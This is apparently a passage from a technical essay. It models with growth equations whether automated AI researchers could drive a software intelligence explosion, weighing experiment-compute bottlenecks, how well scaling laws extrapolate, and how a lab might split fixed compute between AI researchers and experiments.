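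With a limit on level, the size of the testable set, rather than λ and r, determines how far software can improve. If testing the whole set would improve software 100-fold, a software intelligence explosion by Davidson's definition (five orders of magnitude in a year) is impossible, however fast research goes. If it would improve software 100,000-fold, an explosion is possible, and at 63 times the old pace the whole improvement would take two months. Nobody has a good estimate of the set's size. After the initial burst, software could improve only as fast as new chips made more ideas testable.

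This limit differs from the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which capability stops rising once a company has too little compute to use better algorithms. In their case, researchers keep finding better algorithms anyway, so a large delivery of chips would raise capability as soon as the company trained a new model. If researchers can't *test* algorithms, they would have no such improvements ready when the chips arrived and would have to start experimenting then, although a thousandfold larger workforce might not need long.

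Some ideas do seem to have a minimum scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works very badly, if at all, below a certain size. Epoch AI found that some compute-dependent improvements did almost nothing for small models, or made them worse. A researcher who tried such an idea only on a small model would probably drop it.

However, the most valuable known idea, the Transformer, had a very low minimum. It already had a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10^15 operations, which a single modern chip can perform in a few seconds. An idea can therefore become far more valuable with scale and still be easy to spot in a tiny experiment.

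The Chinchilla rule is an intermediate case, because a single comparison with the older rule at 10^20 operations would have shown no benefit. Researchers could see the advantage only by training models of many sizes and extrapolating the trend. The minimum scale for testing an idea therefore depends partly on how well researchers can extrapolate.

### Did a shortage of large experiments slow past progress?

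In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the ten years to 2025. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that period, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Davidson sees no sign that software progress slowed.

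According to growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If x stayed constant, the world's supply of near-frontier experiments would shrink by roughly a quarter each year at those rates, or about 20-fold in a decade. Under a strict minimum with no spare compute, the pace of progress would fall over that decade to about a sixth of its starting level, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

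One reply is that the number of experiments *per company* may matter more than the world total. A company that raises its budget for a new model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of it on 500 experiments, each costing 0.1% of the budget. The world total falls because fewer companies can afford to compete at the frontier, but each remaining company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

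Spending data fit this reply. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If each experiment costs 1% as much as a company's final runs, the rest of the money would pay for about 940 experiments at OpenAI, 710 at Z.ai and 340 at MiniMax. These are upper limits, because some of the money went to generating training data and to models the companies never released.

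But the data cover only about a year for each company, and the reply holds only if the number per company has stayed steady for a decade. The largest runs plausibly took up much less than a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute in 2015, in which case the number has fallen within companies too.

How freely ideas spread determines whether the world total or the company total matters. When laboratories published most of their results, every company could learn from another's large experiment, so the world total was the better measure. Now that the leading companies publish much less, each relies more on its own experiments. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should be able to copy what works and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so it's unclear how much experimenting these companies can avoid.

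Davidson's other premise, that progress didn't slow, is also uncertain. Measured efficiency rises partly because old ideas become more valuable at larger scales, an effect that accounts for about half of past gains on Gundlach and colleagues' figures. This effect could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas.

It's also possible that x rose. Researchers have got better at extrapolating since the first widely used scaling laws for language models appeared in 2020, and a 20-fold rise in x would have cancelled a 20-fold fall in the number of experiments. The record is therefore strong evidence against a strict worldwide minimum that grows in proportion to the largest training run. It is much weaker evidence on whether each company faces a softer shortage.

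### How well small runs predict large ones

Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. consider it unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. The most direct evidence comes from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the losses of small models to predict those of larger ones.

These predictions can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) trained models on particle physics data at 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. It then predicted the losses of five new models, which used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. All five predictions were within 1% of the true loss.

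Language models have given less precise results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the losses of models 2 to 20 times the size of the larger one. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit. The test was demanding because some of the models trained on the same text up to 64 times.

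Loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so an 8% error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern Transformers, that difference is at least 2.3-fold. The four later Transformer improvements they tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, equivalent to a change in loss of less than 3%. Someone who relied on predictions with an 8% error could easily miss all four improvements.

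The errors can also be biased. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the predicted losses tend to be too high for models with about a billion parameters, the largest in the test. If a researcher trains one large model with a new method and compares its loss with the loss predicted for the old method, a prediction that is too high will make the new method look better than it is.

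Choosing between two methods can be easier than predicting the loss of one, because errors that affect both predictions equally cancel out. But it can also be harder, because the difference between the methods may be small and may reverse at larger scales.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied both tasks in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Earlier research had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to small models being very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

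The laws were fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested on models with up to 268 million. With 4 settings tried at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU, so many university laboratories could run this kind of search.

This searching uses up much of the compute saved by small runs. The 256 runs at each of four sizes together use about as much compute as five runs of the 268-million-parameter model, which also needs some tuning, though much less. Extrapolating over this distance therefore saves little compute, if any, even though the largest model in the fit uses about a sixty-fourth of the larger model's compute, which might suggest an x of 64. Companies should do better at the frontier, where even scaled-down experiments use fairly large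 models, which are easier to tune.

Extrapolating further would save much more compute, but the predictions become unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away. This happened because predictions far from the data depend mostly on the estimate of the lowest loss a model could ever reach, and small runs provide very little information about that.

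If researchers can reliably extrapolate only over a fixed multiple of model size, such as tenfold, experiments have to grow in proportion to the frontier, which is the softer form with a constant x. But the limit is partly statistical, and more runs would reduce the error at each size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that halving that error takes about four times as many runs if four hyperparameters matter, and 1.4 times as many if one does. A large automated workforce could plan and analyse huge numbers of tiny runs, so x might well rise after automation.

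Lourie and colleagues also tested where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before each main component rather than after it. Small-scale experiments, which used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter training runs, favoured the same placement at every size tested.

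The extrapolation beyond those sizes was ambiguous. The modern design stayed ahead if both designs could eventually reach the same lowest loss, but the older one appeared to overtake it at larger scales if each had its own lowest loss. Lourie and colleagues chose the modern design partly because it was easier to tune. They knew the accepted answer in advance, unlike a team testing a new idea.

Loss is also only a stand-in for what a company wants to improve. Earlier research that Lourie and colleagues cite found that as few as 39% of practical tasks improve predictably with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes several ways prediction fails. Some abilities can't be detected in small models and appear suddenly in large ones, while performance on other tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers.

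Researchers can largely avoid this problem when they test changes to a model's design. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have equal abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A design that reaches a given loss with less compute is therefore better.

Changing the data breaks this link. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to research on model design, and say that small experiments have little power to predict the effect of new data on large models. If Epoch AI is right that most past gains in efficiency came from better data, small experiments are least reliable for the research that contributed most to those gains.

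## Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Better software can let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can train a model of any given capability with half the compute, so it can test ideas on twice as many models of that capability. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson therefore argues that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, not compute. Labour and experiments would then both grow as software improved, which weakens an objection that assumes one of them stays fixed.

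### Effective experiment compute

Replacing K with K · A^ω, the effective experiment compute, accounts for this effect. The exponent ω (omega) sets how strongly A reduces the compute an experiment needs. If ω is 1, doubling A halves that compute. If ω is 0.5, A must quadruple to halve it, and if ω is 0, A has no effect on it.

The Cobb-Douglas form becomes

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · ((K · A^ω)^γ · L^(1−γ))^λ

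After full automation L rises in proportion to A, so progress keeps accelerating if

φ + λ[(1−γ) + γω] > 1

When ω is 0, this is the plain Cobb-Douglas condition. In the common test case, the left side is 0.8 + 0.4ω, so the condition holds only if ω is above 0.5.

When labour and compute are strong complements, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and research effort grows only as fast as effective experiment compute. For any ω up to 1, the condition is then

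φ + λω > 1

or equivalently ω > 1/r, which is two-thirds in the test case. A strict minimum per experiment leads to the same condition, because the number of experiments the chips can support rises in proportion to A^ω. In the CES form with ρ at −0.2, labour still has a weight of about 11% just after the jump, so an ω of 0.62 is enough at first. The requirement then rises towards two-thirds.

If ω equals 1, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and so does research effort, however easily one input replaces the other. Every form then has the labour-only condition, φ + λ > 1, which doesn't depend on the compute share or σ.

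The first jump doesn't depend on ω, because A is the same just before and just after the new researchers arrive. The jump is still about 4 in the Cobb-Douglas form and 1 under a strict minimum with no spare compute. The value of ω affects only the path afterwards. The table assumes that software had been tripling every year.

| ω | Cobb-Douglas: length of each doubling, relative to the last | Cobb-Douglas: gain in A in the first year | Strict minimum: length of each doubling, relative to the last | Strict minimum: gain in A in the first year |
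|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115% | 23-fold | 132% | 2.5-fold |
| 0.25 | 107% | 38-fold | 119% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 100% | 79-fold | 107% | 2.8-fold |
| 0.67 | 95% | about 180-fold | 100% | 3-fold |
| 1 | 87% | about 32,000-fold | 87% | 3.5-fold |

Under a strict minimum, even a full saving makes little difference in the first year, and the pace takes about four years to rise tenfold. The same saving matters far more in the Cobb-Douglas form because the first jump is larger, so software doubles many more times in the first year.

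### When the gain cancels

Better software doesn't let a lab run more experiments with the same compute if those experiments have to keep up with the scale of frontier models. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Better software multiplies the effective amount of both by the same factor, which cancels, so ω is 0. Chan and colleagues give the same reason for thinking that efficiency gains don't remove the compute bottleneck by themselves.

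Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for its final training run and 900 for experiments. Each experiment needs 1% as much compute as the final run, or one unit, so the company can run 900. Its software then becomes twice as efficient. If the company uses another 100 units to train the best model it can, that model will be more capable than the last. But an experiment at 1% of the new run's scale will still need one unit, so the company can still run only 900 experiments.

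But the company could train its next model only to the old capability. The final run then takes 50 units and each experiment half a unit, so the research budget is enough for 1,800 experiments. A company could also put only part of each gain into more capable models. If that part is a fraction f of the gain on a logarithmic scale, ω is 1−f. In the test case, f would have to be below a half in the Cobb-Douglas form, or below a third under a strict minimum.

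These conditions rest on the assumption that research labour rises in proportion to A. But a gain in *training* efficiency adds to research labour only by making the automated researchers more capable. A company that freezes its frontier instead uses the gain to reduce the compute its experiments need, so the gain doesn't add to its research labour.

If labour therefore rises only as A^f, the Cobb-Douglas condition becomes

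φ + λ[(1−γ)f + γ(1−f)] > 1

In the test case, the left side reaches at most 1, when the company freezes the frontier completely. Under a strict minimum, the company would do best in the long run by dividing the gain equally, which gives 0.9. So in either form, better training alone wouldn't make progress accelerate, and models would also have to take less compute to run.

It is also unclear how long experiments at an old level of capability would stay useful. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one reader imagines that the supply of chips had grown as it did, but that nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The reader suspects that extra compute would have stopped helping because there were too few people to plan so many small experiments. Another replies that researchers could have used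 it to search huge numbers of designs automatically. Automated researchers would remove the shortage of planners, but they wouldn't make a small experiment informative about a method that behaves differently at scale.

### Davidson's equation and the replies to it

Whitfill and Wu had concluded that when σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1, which they thought implausible. In an online discussion of their analysis, Davidson proposed putting A on both inputs:

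dA/dt = A^φ · F(A · K, A · (inference compute))

This is the case where ω is 1. Doubling A doubles both inputs and therefore F, so the right side grows as A^(φ+1), and any φ above 0 is enough for acceleration. The equation sets λ to 1. If λ were 0.6, φ would have to be above 0.4, which is still much easier to meet than Whitfill and Wu's condition. Their objection that a φ above 1 would produce an explosion with human researchers alone doesn't apply here, because φ doesn't have to be above 1.

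Davidson described the result as an explosion in how efficiently a company can run AI algorithms. The company could let the explosion continue for a while, then either use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence or train the improved algorithms with much more compute.

One participant doubted that the two inputs would become cheaper at the same rate. Experiments consist mostly of training models, whereas automated labour consists of running them, and experiments might well see smaller gains. Davidson accepted that the rates could differ and proposed tracking two kinds of efficiency. With λ included, the equations are

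dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F^λ

where A_exp is the efficiency of experiments, A_cog is the efficiency of automated labour, and F now combines A_exp · K with A_cog · (inference compute).

If the inputs are complements, the efficiency that grows more slowly limits the other's growth. Automated labour then explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are *both* above 1, leaving aside the unlikely case of a φ_cog above 1. If φ_cog and λ are both 0.6, for example, φ_exp must be above 0.4. This matches the earlier threshold for ω, because ω settles at (1−φ_cog)/(1−φ_exp) in the long run, which is two-thirds when φ_exp is 0.4. If the inputs are substitutes, only one of the two sums needs to be above 1.

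Complementarity is therefore much less of an obstacle than Whitfill and Wu's original condition implied, provided that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Another participant thought that assuming a proportional reduction was a better first approximation than assuming none, at least for experiments that test small changes to a model's design or data. The doubter accepted that the two compute requirements might converge if research shifts from testing designs to producing training data, because producing data mostly means running models.

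Cunningham and colleagues also separate the efficiency of training models from the efficiency of running them, though they leave experiment compute out of that version of their model. Each kind of efficiency helps researchers improve the other. But if running models more efficiently eventually stops helping research on training, that efficiency can accelerate on its own. A company would then have ever more automated researchers without a matching fall in the compute their experiments need.

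The compute needed per experiment may have to fall almost as fast as the compute needed for automated research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.07 doublings in the amount of automated research a fixed stock of inference compute can do, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The model doesn't include experiments. If they were another input that labour couldn't replace, then on the central estimate the compute needed per experiment would have to fall at least 93% as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the compute needed for a given amount of automated research.

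If A multiplies experiment compute, then experiments have become cheaper faster than chips have, which also affects the measurement of σ. When Whitfill and Wu adjust the price of compute for this in a robustness check, their estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and researchers mild complements instead of substitutes. However, better software also increases the effective quantity of compute per researcher, and the check appears to adjust only the price. Adjusting both should give an estimate between 1 and 2.58.

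### Separate feedback exponents for compute and labour

An informal model published online in March 2026 makes the feedback to labour adjustable as well. It describes a world in which the supply of chips has stopped growing. In the notation used here, it is roughly

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (K · A^ω)^(γλ) · (L₀ · A^ψ)^((1−γ)λ)

L₀ is the research labour available at the start, and ψ (psi) is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A makes that labour more effective. (The original doesn't require the exponents on the two brackets to add up to λ.) With K and L₀ fixed, progress accelerates if

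φ + λ[(1−γ)ψ + γω] > 1

Davidson's equation sets both ω and ψ to 1, while the conditions at the start of this section set only ψ to 1. In the test case, the condition simplifies to ψ + 2ω > 2. If better software makes automated researchers smarter as well as more numerous, so that ψ is 1.5, any ω above 0.25 meets the condition. If ψ is above 2, the condition holds even if better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

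This trade-off exists only because the model is Cobb-Douglas. With strong complements, ψ and ω would each have to exceed two-thirds, and extra intelligence would not make up for a low ω unless it also made experiments more informative.

The model's author stresses that the size of the feedback to labour matters and that there is no historical precedent for estimating it. The author also thinks that software is currently raising effective compute quickly, citing Epoch AI's research on language models, and expects this to slow as software approaches the limits of the hardware. But Epoch AI measured the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which is evidence for a high ω only if a useful experiment needs a model with a given level of performance, rather than one of a given size relative to the frontier.

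Even a high ω might not be enough. The author takes φ to be negative, as economists have estimated for the wider economy. If φ were zero and λ were 0.6, ψ + 2ω would still have to exceed 5, so ψ would have to be above 3 if ω were 1.

### Three kinds of improvement

How much cheaper experiments get depends on what researchers improve. A faster kernel, a low-level program that carries out a particular calculation on a chip, speeds up the same operations in small and large runs. This suggests an ω close to 1 if the company doesn't use the gain to train larger models. The saving may be smaller for an experiment with a new kind of network layer, since nobody will have written a fast kernel for it yet.

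Better kernels can't sustain an explosion, though, because they stop saving compute once the code uses a chip's full capacity. Individual gains can also be small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithmic improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%. If experiments took 1% less compute, the pace of progress under a strict minimum would rise by about 0.6%.

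A more data-efficient training method is harder to classify. Suppose a model learns as much from half the text, so training it takes half the compute. Then ω is about 1 for a researcher who needs a model good enough at mathematics to test a new way of teaching it proofs. It is 0 for a researcher testing whether training remains stable over a certain number of steps, because the number of steps hasn't changed. Reaching the same capability with less training could also shorten leading training runs, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more.

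Such a method doesn't change how much compute the finished model needs to run. A method that reduces the compute needed to generate text, by contrast, allows more automated researchers to run but does little for experiments that consist of ordinary training. It does help with reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at each problem.

Methods that help only large runs suggest an ω of 0. The Chinchilla rule, for example, brings almost no benefit at 10^20 operations, so it did not reduce the compute that small experiments need. The effect could even be negative, because if a laboratory adopts a method that works only above a certain size, researchers may have to test every later idea on models at least that large.

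Past progress was a mixture of these cases, and the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough average. If A measures efficiency at the frontier, ω is the logarithm of the gain at the size of an experiment divided by the logarithm of the gain at the frontier. That ratio equals the share of past progress that came from ideas at a fixed scale, so ω is 0.37 for experiments of 10^16 operations and 0.57 for experiments of 10^18. For experiments that use 1% of a frontier run's compute, the scaling exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured imply a gain of about 560-fold and an ω of 0.78.

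In the test case, the smallest of these experiments would miss both thresholds, those at 10^18 operations would pass only the Cobb-Douglas one, and those at 1% of the frontier would pass both. Experiments at 1% of the frontier save the most compute, but only if the company stops making its frontier models more capable. These figures mostly leave out gains from better data and from work after initial training.

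### Has φ already counted the saving?

Multiplying out the Cobb-Douglas form with ω gives

dA/dt = θ · K^(γλ) · A^(φ+γλω) · L^((1−γ)λ)

When better software reduces the compute that experiments need, the effect is the same as a higher φ. Suppose this was already happening in the past, and an economist estimates the exponent on A from that period, accounting for researchers and chips but not for the reduction in compute per experiment. The estimate is then φ + γλω, and treating it as φ and adding ω again counts the reduction twice.

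If the test case's φ of 0.6 came from such an estimate, and ω had been 1 all along, the effect of past ideas would be only 0.2 once the saving in experiment compute is removed. After automation, φ + λ would then be 0.8 and progress would fade, exactly as in the original Cobb-Douglas calculation. The threshold of 0.5 for ω applies only if φ excludes that saving.

The same problem affects any attempt to correct existing forecasts. Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which Forethought published, hold experiment compute constant while labour rises with software, so ω is 0. On their middle estimates, φ + (1−γ)λ is 1.05, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Adding an ω of 1 would raise the total to 1.35, and each doubling would take 78% as long as the last. But their estimate of returns starts from historical data that may already reflect cheaper experiments.

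Davidson could reply that fixed compute would change how companies behave. While their supply of chips was growing, companies used better software to train more capable models, and their experiments may have grown to match. If so, ω was close to 0 and historical estimates of φ don't include any reduction in compute per experiment. A company with a fixed supply of chips could achieve that reduction for the first time by keeping the capability of its frontier models fixed. This argument for adding ω to the historical figures is coherent, but it requires the company to hold back its own models during a race to improve them. It also requires experiments on those models to remain a good guide to larger ones.

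Even if ω had been 0 in the past and rose to 1 after automation, progress might not accelerate. It would accelerate only if r were above 1, and the growth rates for OpenAI gave an r of about 0.96 when research effort included compute. At that value, progress would still slow down, though very gradually.

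## Dividing fixed compute between automated researchers and experiments

The common test case so far has raised labour a thousandfold while holding experiment compute constant, as if the new researchers needed none of the laboratory's compute. If the laboratory's supply is fixed, every automated researcher uses compute that could have run experiments.

Let s be the share of research compute that runs automated researchers, which leaves 1−s for experiments. (Final training runs compete for the same chips, but the sums here leave them out.) Set total research compute at 1, all of which ran experiments before automation, and set the old human workforce at 1 as well. Once automated researchers do all the work,

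K = 1 − s and L = a · s

where a is the workforce the laboratory could run if it gave researchers every chip. As software improves, each researcher needs less compute and a rises.

Tadepalli models only the compute that runs researchers and leaves the division of compute among its different roles to future research. But the equations already imply that the laboratory only has to choose the split that makes A rise fastest today, because that split is also the quickest way to reach any later level of A.

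### The best split under each form

Suppose the pace of progress has an exponent x on labour and y on experiment compute. Moving a little compute to researchers raises the pace in proportion to x/s and lowers it in proportion to y/(1−s). The two effects balance when

s = x / (x + y)

This is the rule that linked budgets to exponents, with chips in place of money.

In the Cobb-Douglas form, x is (1−γ)λ and y is γλ, so s = 1−γ, which is one third in the test case. This share stays the same however little compute each automated researcher needs.

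With a discovery multiplier, where compute multiplies the stock of ideas inside the equation, the exponents are λ and μφ, so

s = λ / (λ + μφ)

If μ is 0.5, automated researchers in the test case get 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of the compute. This share is also constant. A Cobb-Douglas form with an experiment-compute share of one third would give the same split, so we can't distinguish the two forms by looking at how a laboratory divides its compute.

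In the CES form the exponents change as labour grows, and the best s equals labour's current weight in research effort. Solving for it gives

s / (1−s) = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ · a^(σ−1)

When σ is below 1, the optimal share of compute for running researchers falls as each researcher needs less compute. With ρ at −0.2 and a weight of two thirds on experiment compute, the optimal share is 15% if the chips could run 1,000 times the old workforce and 5% if they could run a million times the old workforce. When σ is above 1, the share rises towards 100%, because researchers can then substitute well enough for experiments.

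If each experiment needs a strict minimum of compute, the laboratory wants just enough researchers to use the remaining compute. If the human staff were already using all the compute, then a · s = 1−s, so s = 1/(1+a). When a is 1,000, the researchers' share of compute is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as a rises. The share would fall more slowly if experiments also came to need less compute, and it would not fall at all if compute per experiment fell as fast as compute per researcher (ω = 1). As researchers need less compute to run, they might also think for longer about each experiment.

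A use multiplier alone gives no sensible answer. Experiments don't affect the pace of discovery in this form, so the best s is 100%, which leaves no compute for experiments. The form can guide the choice only if experiment compute also enters in one of the other ways. With a Cobb-Douglas bracket, for example, the best share is again a third.

The table shows how much the first jump shrinks when automated researchers have to share chips with experiments. Each row uses a = 1,000 and the best split between the two.

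| Form | Best share for researchers | First jump if researchers run on extra chips | First jump if they share the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, or an uncompleted use multiplier | 100% | 63 | 63 |
| Discovery multiplier, μ = 0.5 | 67% | 63 | 36 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 33% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 15% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Strict minimum, no spare compute | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

In the Cobb-Douglas test case, sharing compute between automated researchers and experiments makes progress about a third slower than it would be if the researchers used no compute. The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration don't change in any row. When total compute is fixed, moving chips from one use to the other can multiply the pace by some factor, but it can't keep raising it.

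Moderate errors in dividing compute slow progress only modestly. A laboratory that gave researchers two thirds of its compute when the right share was one third would lose 13% of its pace in the Cobb-Douglas test case. If the true form were instead a strict minimum and the laboratory gave researchers a third, it would lose about 22%. Only extreme errors do serious damage, such as giving researchers 0.1% when the Cobb-Douglas form holds, which reduces the pace by 63%. A company therefore has little reason to get close to the best split, so its actual split is imprecise evidence of the exponents.

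### A fivefold cut in compute

Sharing compute between researchers and experiments also makes progress slow more when a laboratory loses chips. Suppose its compute falls fivefold in the Cobb-Douglas test case. If the researchers are human, only experiments shrink, and the pace of progress falls by a factor of 5^(γλ) = 5^0.4, or about 1.9. If the researchers are automated, both inputs shrink fivefold and so does research effort, so the pace falls by a factor of 5^λ = 5^0.6, or about 2.6. The best split still gives a third of the compute to the automated researchers.

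An informal estimate from an online discussion of whether chip export controls would slow algorithmic research gives larger slowdowns for the same cut. The estimated slowdown is about 2-fold with a fixed human staff and 3.5-fold after full automation.

The reasoning is also Cobb-Douglas, but it treats thinking speed and the number of researchers separately. Thinking speed and experiment compute each get an exponent of 0.5. With human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute therefore slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2, close to the halving that the *AI 2027* interviews implied. After automation, the cut also reduces how many researchers can run in parallel, but not how fast or how well each one thinks. Because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, their number gets half the exponent of speed, 0.25. The exponents for experiment compute and number of researchers add up to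 0.75, so progress slows by a factor of 3.3. The final estimate is slightly higher, 3.5, on the grounds that experiments will probably matter more once research is automated and that having fewer chips might also slow the researchers.

The two calculations give similar figures for what automation adds. In the test case, losing automated researchers contributes a factor of 5^0.2, or about 1.4, compared with 1.5 in the informal estimate before rounding. Most of the remaining gap comes from experiments. The test case applies the penalty for duplicated effort to everything, including experiments, which lowers their exponent to 0.4, while the informal estimate applies it only to parallel researchers. Nobody seems to have measured whether a laboratory's thousandth experiment duplicates earlier ones as much as its thousandth researcher duplicates the work of other researchers.

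The other forms give the following slowdowns, with φ and λ at 0.6:

| Form | Slowdown with human researchers | Slowdown with automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only, or an uncompleted use multiplier | none | 2.6 |
| Discovery multiplier, μ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Strict minimum, no spare compute | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Four of the five rows give the same result once research is automated. The researchers and experiments then all run on chips, and in those four forms a fivefold cut in compute reduces research effort fivefold, whatever the compute share. A sudden compute shortage would therefore be better evidence about the equation if it happened while the researchers were still human.

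### How much compute automated researchers use now

Before coding agents were widespread, people debating automated research could only guess at the split. One sceptic objected that running AI engineers would take compute already used for experiments around the clock. A reply estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year. Spending the same sum on experiments would give each copy only about one rented graphics processor. Giving a single researcher 2,000 processors would cost about $35 million a year. The reply predicted that companies would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running researchers, which would put s at no more than 17%.

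OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the 9 July announcement of a new model family, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference rose 100-fold over six months. Agents' token use inside the company grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI adds that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own.

The announcement doesn't give the share. It rose a hundredfold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% at most, and probably far less. If it had reached 1% in July, the same growth would have taken it past a third by the end of November, so growth at this rate can't last long.

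The two growth figures are also hard to reconcile. If they covered the same work, each token would have needed at least four and a half times as much compute by the end, and more if total research compute was growing. Larger models could explain some of that increase. The announcement also mentions AI use by teams outside research, which the token figure may include.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has kept climbing. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that growth rate on their recent use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at those prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents were then running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human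 workday, up from less than one before June. This ratio counts running time, so it doesn't show that research labour had quadrupled.

The dollar figures allow a rough guess at the share. A research organisation of 1,000 people with that pattern of use would consume at least $235 million of inference over 250 working days. That is 2.4% of a $10 billion compute budget, or less if the models cost less to run than OpenAI charges for them. The headcount and the budget are invented for illustration, and a few very heavy users could raise the total a lot. Still, a share of a few per cent in August is more plausible than a third.

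Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could clear up.

### Why the surge fits every form

A hundredfold rise in automated researchers' share of compute is compatible with a strict minimum. While they are replacing human researchers, their share starts near zero under every form and has to rise to its best level. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would fit the strict minimum in the first table, a rise from 0.33% to 33% would fit the Cobb-Douglas form, and a rise from 0.67% to 67% would fit the discovery multiplier. The strict minimum implies a falling share only after automation, when there is no human work left to replace and each automated researcher needs less compute.

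The Cobb-Douglas form shows how abrupt the switch can be. While the human staff remain, labour is 1 + a · s, and the best share becomes

s = (1−γ) − γ/a

or zero if this is negative. In the test case, automated researchers aren't worth any chips until a exceeds 2, meaning that the laboratory's whole stock of compute could run more than twice its human workforce. This is the sceptic's objection in algebraic form, and at that stage it's correct. Above the threshold the share climbs very fast. It goes from 0.3% to 30% while a rises only tenfold, from about 2 to 20. A hundredfold surge can therefore come from a modest improvement in AI labour, without any change in how well labour replaces experiments.

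In practice the switch is gradual and uneven, because AI takes over research one task at a time. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Each newly automated task moves some work from paid staff to chips, which raises s even if experiments remain the tightest constraint.

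The number of experiments also doesn't show whether labour or compute was limiting research. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If compute had been constant, more experiments of the same size would have meant that the chips had spare capacity and labour had been the limit. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, and the average experiment may have become smaller.

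Companies can move compute between some uses quickly. In August, security restrictions cut the compute that OpenAI allotted to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. But that compute moved from one kind of training to another, which is easier than judging whether running more automated researchers is worth running fewer experiments.

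The researchers' share of compute, s, would become more informative once AI does nearly all the research and the compute needed to run each AI researcher keeps falling. In the CES form, a tenfold fall in that compute multiplies s/(1−s) by 10^(σ−1), which is about 0.7 if ρ is −0.2 and 1.8 if ρ is 0.2. A steady decline in the share would suggest that researchers and experiments are complements, and a steady rise that they are substitutes, provided that the compute needed per experiment wasn't also falling. If it fell just as fast, the share would stay level for any σ. A level share could therefore mean either that the plain Cobb-Douglas form holds, in which case progress in the test case fades, or that ω is 1, in which case progress accelerates.

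## What data from AI companies say about the equations

When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if it can easily substitute one for the other, and will barely change its mix if it can't. Whitfill and Wu used this difference to make the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI research. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they got opposite answers depending on how compute enters the equation.

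### Compute per worker at four companies

The method assumes that each company buys its research effort as cheaply as it can. In the CES form, the cheapest mix of inputs satisfies

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/q)

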